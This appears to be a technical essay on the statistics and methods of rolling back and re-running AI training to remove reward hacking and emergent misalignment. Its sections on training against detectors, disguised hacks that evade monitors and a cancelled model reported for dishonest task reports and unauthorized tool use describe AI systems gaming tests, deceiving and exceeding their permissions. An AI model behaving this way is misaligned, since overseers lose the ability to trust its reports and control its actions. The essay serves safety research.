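Suppose a successful hack earns a reward of 1 if the detector misses it and 0 otherwise. If the detector catches it with probability $d$, its expected reward is $1 - d$. An obvious hack with $d = 0.9$ earns 0.1 on average, and a well-disguised one with $d = 0.1$ earns 0.9. On tasks where honest attempts fail, training strengthens the disguised hack far more than the obvious one. The number of detected hacks falls whether the model has stopped hacking or now hacks in ways that the detector misses. Xiaomi's figure of 2% has this weakness because it counts only confirmed hacks.

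A model is under less pressure to hide its hacks if it can usually earn the reward without hacking, or if disguised hacks are so hard to produce that they almost never occur. Developers can also use a detector without putting it in the reward. When it finds a hack, they can remove the loophole from the environment, so that both the obvious and the disguised versions fail. Or they can keep a second detector out of training and use it only to check the result. The coding model's monitor is more useful after a rollback if the model was never rewarded for passing it during the second run.

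### Permitting the hack during training

Sometimes a reward hack does little harm, and developers worry more about what else the model learns from it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in narrow areas such as car maintenance and legal advice. The model then also gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. When they studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they did not find this broad misalignment, but deception and sabotage of oversight increased.

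*Inoculation prompting* targets this wider effect. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that the hack is permitted. A model that games the tests is then following its instructions, so it has less reason to learn to break rules in general. The developers hope that the model will behave normally once they remove the permission.

Tan and colleagues tested inoculation prompting in 2025. According to the summary in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), it reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. But the unwanted behaviour remained latent, and suitable prompts could bring much of it back.

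Inoculation doesn't change how much reward the hack earns, so the coding model's test-gaming mechanism would probably form again. Whether that is a failure depends on which structure the developers wanted to prevent. They still have to close the loophole if they need code that does its job. But inoculation may help even when the mechanism returns, if their main concern is that test-gaming will lead to deception in other tasks.

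### Changing how training proceeds

Settings such as the learning rate and weight decay can affect which solution training finds, even though they don't change which behaviour earns reward. Weight decay pushed the bracket networks towards different rules depending on their depth, so a setting that suppresses a structure in one network may not suppress it in another.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested one setting by branching two runs from the same checkpoint. In one run, each update used attempts at only one of four kinds of task, in rotation. The reward on office tasks fell to zero at step 25, and the model's tool calls failed. In the other run, every update mixed all four kinds, and the reward stayed stable.

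The likely reason is that the training system generates attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, and three updates on other tasks could change the model considerably before the next office update. The comparison appears to rest on one run of each kind, but it shows a failure that resembled the earlier collapses, and developers avoided that failure without changing the tasks.

Developers can also freeze the part of a network where the structure forms. Xiaomi's larger model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a *router* that sends each token to a few of them. *MiMo-V2.6* compares two reinforcement-learning runs that differed only in whether training could change the router. When training could change it, the router began to concentrate tokens on a few experts. In one layer, the busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average within 20 steps, and the share of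 experts that received almost no tokens rose from 0.5% to 22%. With the router frozen, both figures stayed roughly constant and benchmark performance improved normally.

Xiaomi's team also tried a partial rollback, restoring only the router of the step-20 model to its state before reinforcement learning. The load became balanced again, and benchmark scores did not change. Unlike an ordinary rollback, this kept everything else the model had learned. But it worked because the unwanted pattern came from a known and separable part of the network. The coding model's mechanism may be spread over many layers, and if the developers freeze the heads that carried it in the first run, it could form in other heads.

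Lowering the learning rate can reduce emergent misalignment, but possibly only by delaying it. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, using 3% of the default learning rate. The gap in alignment between this model and one trained on secure code shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale. The model still learned 97.7% as much of the coding task as it did at the default rate.

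The experiments used only one reduced learning rate, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints. A low rate makes each weight change smaller, so the run may have ended before it reached the misalignment that a longer run would produce. The SimHack runs with a lower learning rate probably also ended too soon for hacking to take over. No learning-rate schedule clearly prevented misalignment in the models trained on risky financial advice. To tell whether a lower rate changes the outcome or only delays it, developers would have to train at that rate until the model reached the same loss as before.

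### Stopping before the structure forms

If a structure forms late, developers may not need a second run, because they can return to a checkpoint from before it formed and keep that model. Schreiber and Goldstein tested how much useful learning developers would lose by doing this in the case of emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained a second copy of each model on secure code to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning itself. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment. A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than its secure-code copy.

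Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard with both random seeds. Three others met it with just one. That is weak evidence that an ordinary re-run would avoid the problem in these three, because their results differed less between seeds than meeting the standard with only one seed suggests. With Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the insecure copy scored 2.06 points worse with one seed and 0.99 points worse with the other, and the smaller gap narrowly missed significance.

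The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. For each affected run, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without a significant gap:

| Model | Last safe step of 40 (one value per affected seed) | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
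| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

By the last safe step, the models had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs.

Developers need to test each run as it trains, rather than reuse a stopping point from an earlier run. With the two Qwen3-235B runs, a developer who saw that the first was safe at step 24 and stopped the second there would have kept a misaligned model.

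The definition of a safe checkpoint is also lenient, because a gap that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially when scores are noisy. Choosing the last checkpoint that passes also favours one that passed by luck. A cautious developer would stop somewhat earlier and lose a little more task performance.

Early stopping worked much less well when the training material was close to the unwanted behaviour. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned. On average, the last safe checkpoint came after 39% of the eventual fall in training loss. No model had a safe checkpoint that kept 90% of its progress, and one had no safe checkpoint. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the test included questions about harm and safety, and reckless medical advice is harmful.

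Untruthfulness was a partial exception. In 13 of the runs on insecure code, the model became less truthful on a separate test of common falsehoods. Early stopping avoided this in 11 of them with almost no loss of task performance. In the other two, truthfulness declined before the model had learned much of the task. In one of these, no checkpoint was safe once the model had learned 6% of the task.

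A model that looks safe at an early checkpoint may already be partly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When prompted to be "evil", the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, against 36% for the copy trained on secure code and 74% for the copy fully trained on insecure code. Most of its bad behaviour could therefore be a general effect of fine-tuning. But the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers to 43–48% of such prompts, about twice the rate of the secure copy and close to the fully trained model's 52–53%, so stopping early seems to have hidden its misalignment more than prevented it.

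Fine-tuning a model after it has become misaligned may also work. After Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples, their test no longer detected the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This would take far less compute than repeating a long run, but developers would have to check for latent misalignment here too.

For the coding model, early stopping means keeping the checkpoint from step 8,000 and skipping the rest of training. This is reasonable if the model has already learned most of what the developers need.

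### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision with a much larger model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship, at the end of September 2026 because the model fell short of its safety standards. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done during a task, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. It also sometimes exceeded what the user had authorized, for example by using outside tools without asking, even when this could be unsafe.

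The same model had improved at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Training may have rewarded persistence without sufficiently penalizing overreach, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If so, another run with the same reward would probably produce the same problem, and weakening the reward for persistence might bring back the tendency to give up.

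The company plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. It has given no new release date, and it does not appear to have said publicly whether it will return to an earlier checkpoint, what it has changed in any further training, or whether the problem has come back.

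## What a clean second run shows

If the monitor finds nothing after a re-run, that one run is very weak evidence about the re-formation probability $p$, which is how often training from this checkpoint produces the mechanism. The coding model's developers may want to conclude only that their current network doesn't contain the mechanism. That conclusion depends on both $p$ and how often the monitor misses a mechanism that is present.

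### How little a few clean runs rule out

If the monitor never missed the mechanism, and each re-run formed it independently with probability $p$, all of $n$ re-runs would stay clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Re-runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the re-formation probability |
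|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same bound for small drug trials in which no patient has a given side effect. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

*Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) gives a small example using neural networks that grow a picture of a flower cell by cell. Two training runs failed. The researchers retrained each at two lower learning rates, and all four new runs succeeded. Even if we count the four as repeats of the same training setup, the failure rate could still be as high as 53%. The researchers also replayed one failed run and found a usable network at step 1,053 of 8,000, but cautioned that one replay isn't enough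 to estimate how often this happens.

The discarded run, in which the mechanism formed, also counts as evidence. For developers who began with no idea of the rate, that run alone gives an average $p$ of 2/3. After $n$ clean re-runs, the average is $2/(n+3)$, which is 50% after one, 25% after five and 15% after ten.

These figures assume that each run could have ended differently, so 59 exact replays count as only one observation. They also depend on how well the runs were checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any trial that found no side effects how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. Re-runs likewise need to train long enough for a late mechanism to appear. If the monitor misses a share $m$ of mechanisms, the bound must be divided by $1 - m$. With a monitor that misses half of the mechanisms,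 ten clean re-runs would allow a rate of up to 52%.

### How many repeats developers can afford

Restarting a 10,000-step run from step 8,000 repeats a fifth of the training, so 59 re-runs take nearly 12 times the compute of the original run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Repeating the last fifth of those runs 59 times would have cost about $5.9 billion, more than the whole budget. Final runs took a larger share of this spending at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (23%) and Z.ai (12%), so their budgets would cover even fewer repeats.

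Published research seldom comes close to 59 runs either. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) repeated their main recipe three times at 16,000 GPU-hours per run, but ran it only once at 100,000. *SPICE* (2026), a pre-training study, uses one seed per configuration because of the cost. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), showing that a reinforcement-learning recipe improves a score by 2 percentage points takes about a hundred runs per recipe if the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points.

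A single clean run may also be weak evidence that a change to the recipe worked. If the structure returns in half of unchanged re-runs, a changed re-run will stay clean half the time even if the change does nothing, and developers would need five clean runs in a row to reduce the probability of a chance result to about 3%. If the structure returns in 95% of unchanged re-runs, one clean run is almost as strong evidence, because it would happen by chance only 5% of the time. A changed re-run is therefore most informative when developers already know that the structure nearly always returns without the change.

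*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recommends repeating the unchanged recipe first for a similar reason. Across three seeds of one fine-tuning recipe for a 35-billion-parameter model, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than any change to the data or recipe had moved it. But all three models reasoned in Greek 100% of the time, as intended. Developers have to measure how much the property they care about varies between runs, because variation in accuracy is a poor guide to it.

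### Repeating the run until the monitor is silent

Developers who want one clean network, and don't need to know $p$ precisely, could roll back repeatedly until the monitor is silent and keep that network. Let $m$ be the *miss rate*, the chance that the monitor is silent when the mechanism is present, and $f$ the *false-alarm rate*, the chance that it reports a mechanism that isn't there. A re-run contains the mechanism and passes with probability $pm$. It lacks the mechanism and passes with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. The chance that an accepted network contains the mechanism is therefore

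$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $f = 0.05$, this gives:

| Re-formation probability | Average number of re-runs until one passes | Chance that the accepted network has the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 3% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 10% |
| 80% | 3.7 | 30% |
| 95% | 7.0 | 67% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91% |

Out of 1,000 re-runs at $p = 0.95$, 950 have the mechanism, and the monitor misses 95 of them. Only 50 lack it, and false alarms remove two or three of those. That leaves the developers to choose from about 95 networks with the mechanism and 47 without it. Repeating the run produces plenty of clean networks when the outcome depends on chance, but so few when the mechanism nearly always returns that most of the networks that pass the monitor still have it.

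A miss leaves developers with a bad network, while a false alarm only adds a re-run. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves a similar result for picking the best of many model outputs with an imperfect yes-or-no scorer. Wrongly accepted outputs permanently limit the quality of the selection, while wrongly rejected ones only slow the search. Developers with compute to spare should therefore lower the monitor's threshold for flagging a network. If this cut the miss rate to 1% and raised false alarms to 50%, the chance of a bad network at $p = 0.95$ would fall from 67% to 28%, but they would need 29 re-runs on average.

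In practice they don't know $p$, and each rejected run is evidence that it is high. Say they consider values of 50% and 95% equally plausible after the original run. If the first re-run passes, the chance that its network contains the mechanism is 22%. If six re-runs fail and the seventh passes, the chance is 61%, even though the seventh network passed the same test.

For this reason, developers should count and keep the runs they reject. *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026), a study of decoding video from brain recordings, has a sensible rule for runs that an automatic check flags as failures. The researchers repeat each one with a new seed, stop after three attempts so that they can't keep searching for a preferred answer, and save every discarded run. In two sets of experiments, the check flagged 10–11% of runs. If the coding model's monitor rejected all three re-runs, the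 developers would do better to change the recipe than to try a fourth time.

### Selecting with a detector and training against it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that selecting networks with a monitor differs in kind from training a network to pass it. In its example, 90% of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but every misaligned model that fails has weights close to those of a model that passes.

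If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss, the likely result is a model that passes but still has a 90% chance of being misaligned, because training can turn a failing model into a similar one that passes. If the developer trains without the penalty, tests the finished model and discards it if it fails, half the accepted models are aligned. This follows from the formula above with $p = 0.9$ and $m = f = 0.1$. The post compares the test to looking for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a sentence, which works well unless a poster down the street announces the sentence and offers a million pounds for translating it.

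For the selection step, the argument is just Bayes' rule, and I can find nothing wrong with it given its assumptions.

The result for training is less certain, according to the post, because it depends on how the penalty changes the path gradient descent takes.

The longest reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, accepts the rule and disputes the conclusion. It writes the odds that an accepted model is aligned as a product:

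$$\text{odds after passing} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds before testing}$$

Training against a test usually lowers the first factor, but it can raise the second. In the original example the factors are 9 and 1/9, which gives even odds. If training against the test made it useless, the first factor would fall to 1. But if that training also produced aligned models 60% of the time, the odds would be 1.5, which is better than selection achieves. This could happen if the penalty acts early, while the model is too weak to fake a pass and its goals are still forming. Neither post has data on whether it does.

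Another objection in the reply is that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, because the same people thought of them and the same facts about the world decide whether they work. This is even more true of re-runs from one checkpoint, which share a recipe and most of their training history. The reply's advice is to use a good test on throwaway runs to identify bad recipes, and to reject runs early in training where possible. For the coding model, testing each re-run at step 9,000 as well as step 10,000 would save compute on runs that fail the earlier test.

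If the developers only reshuffle the data before each new run, the monitor's results don't affect what the next run learns. If they adjust the training recipe after each failure until the monitor stops flagging problems, they may gradually find one that produces problems the monitor can't detect. The original post acknowledges this risk but notes that overfitting to validation tests has been a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

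Selecting a model's outputs and then training on them is a form of training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used a separate reward model to select outputs from four language models and fine-tuned each model on the selected outputs, with 20 runs for each of four kinds of unwanted behaviour. Reward hacking fell in 65% of runs and emergent misalignment in 75%, but sycophancy fell in only 10% and consistently grew. Choosing among finished networks doesn't change their weights, so it can't amplify a behaviour in this way.

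### Whether the miss rate holds for the second run

The 10% miss rate in these calculations is invented, and a real one is hard to measure because the developers at step 10,000 have only one network known to contain the mechanism. The bound for clean runs applies here too, so a monitor would have to catch the mechanism in 29 such networks, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 10%.

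A detector may also respond to something that accompanies the structure. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tests detectors that read a model's internal state for signs of reward hacking as it writes code. It scores each detector by the chance that it ranks a random hack above a random honest attempt. When the researchers completed the labels on one part of the test data, the number of known hacks rose from 4,323 to 5,466, and the score of some simple detectors fell from 0.995 to 0.977. Those detectors had partly learned to detect whether the code passed its tests. If the coding model's monitor had the same flaw, its miss rate would change whenever a re-run passed tests more or less often than the original.

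The returning structure could also take a form that the monitor doesn't recognize. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) fine-tuned a model while penalizing a set of internal features linked to emergent misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but with further training the misalignment came back despite the penalty. The penalty may have pushed the model towards another route, which selection would not do. Still, the other route existed, and a re-run could take it by chance. The relevant miss rate is the monitor's rate on mechanisms formed from this checkpoint, which could be far from its average on other networks.

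Behavioural tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a long-running model whose failures the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Staff noticed the failures during limited internal use, paused access, and built new evaluations based on them. Anthropic used automated researchers to correct alignment failures, but calls such evaluations only proxies for real-world misalignment. It did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

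### Small models as stand-ins

Large runs are too expensive to repeat, so developers may repeat small ones instead. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

Small runs can save a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues fitted their reward-hacking simulator using ten small-model runs, which took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 each. The simulator's ranking of eight recipes for the larger model by typical onset of hacking had a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for rankings based on five real runs per recipe. This is good evidence that small runs can help developers compare recipes. But the larger model had only 4 billion weights,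 and both models trained on the same puzzles with the same loopholes. The simulator also predicted when hacking would take over, not whether a discarded mechanism would return.

Results can also reverse with scale. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement-learning methods that did better at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones. They could often predict this by fitting a curve to the early part of a run, but that curve describes the average pass rate, and no comparable curve exists for an unwanted mechanism. Zhao and colleagues found that larger networks were more likely to learn to handle longer sums in their addition experiment. An exploit that takes similar skill could be rare in small re-runs and almost certain in a large one.

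Small runs also can't show whether the large run at step 8,000 was already bound to develop the mechanism, because they have no equivalent checkpoint.

### Checking the monitor with a second detector

An experiment on a small model could test these assumptions directly. Deng and colleagues' programming puzzles would suit it, because running the full tests and inspecting any test function that the model wrote shows whether an attempt was a hack, without relying on the network's internals. It might go as follows:

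1. Take a run in which hacking became dominant, and use a few trial branches to find a late checkpoint from which it nearly always returns and an early one from which it returns about half the time.
2. Train 60 branches from each checkpoint to the same step, sampling new attempts each time, and keep all 120 networks.
3. Fit the first detector to the internal state of the original run, fix its threshold, and let it accept or reject each branch.
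4. Apply a second detector, built by a different method from different networks, to every branch, including the rejected ones. It plays no part in the selection.
5. Test every branch on unfamiliar puzzles, some with a new kind of loophole and some with none.
6. Train another 60 branches from each checkpoint with a reward penalty whenever the first detector fires.

The first 120 branches would show whether the detector's miss rate is the same at both checkpoints and for new forms of the hack. They would also show whether the formula correctly predicts the share of bad networks among the accepted ones. The penalized branches would address the dispute between the two posts. If training against the detector mainly teaches concealment, the second detector and the unfamiliar puzzles should expose more hacking among the penalized networks that pass than among the selected ones. All 240 runs would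 take at most about 12,000 GPU-hours with the 4-billion-weight model, or 3,200 with the smaller one. Running part of the experiment at both sizes would show how well the small model's miss rate predicts the larger one's.

In a real rollback, the value of a second detector depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each detector has a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the developers accept only networks that pass both. At $p = 0.95$, the chance that an accepted network is bad would be 67% with one detector and 17% with two whose errors are independent. If the second detector missed half of the mechanisms that the first one missed, the chance would still be 51%. Two detectors fitted to the same discarded network probably miss many of the same mechanisms, so the developers should build the second from other examples of test-gaming, or rely on behaviour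 in tasks that were not used to build either detector.
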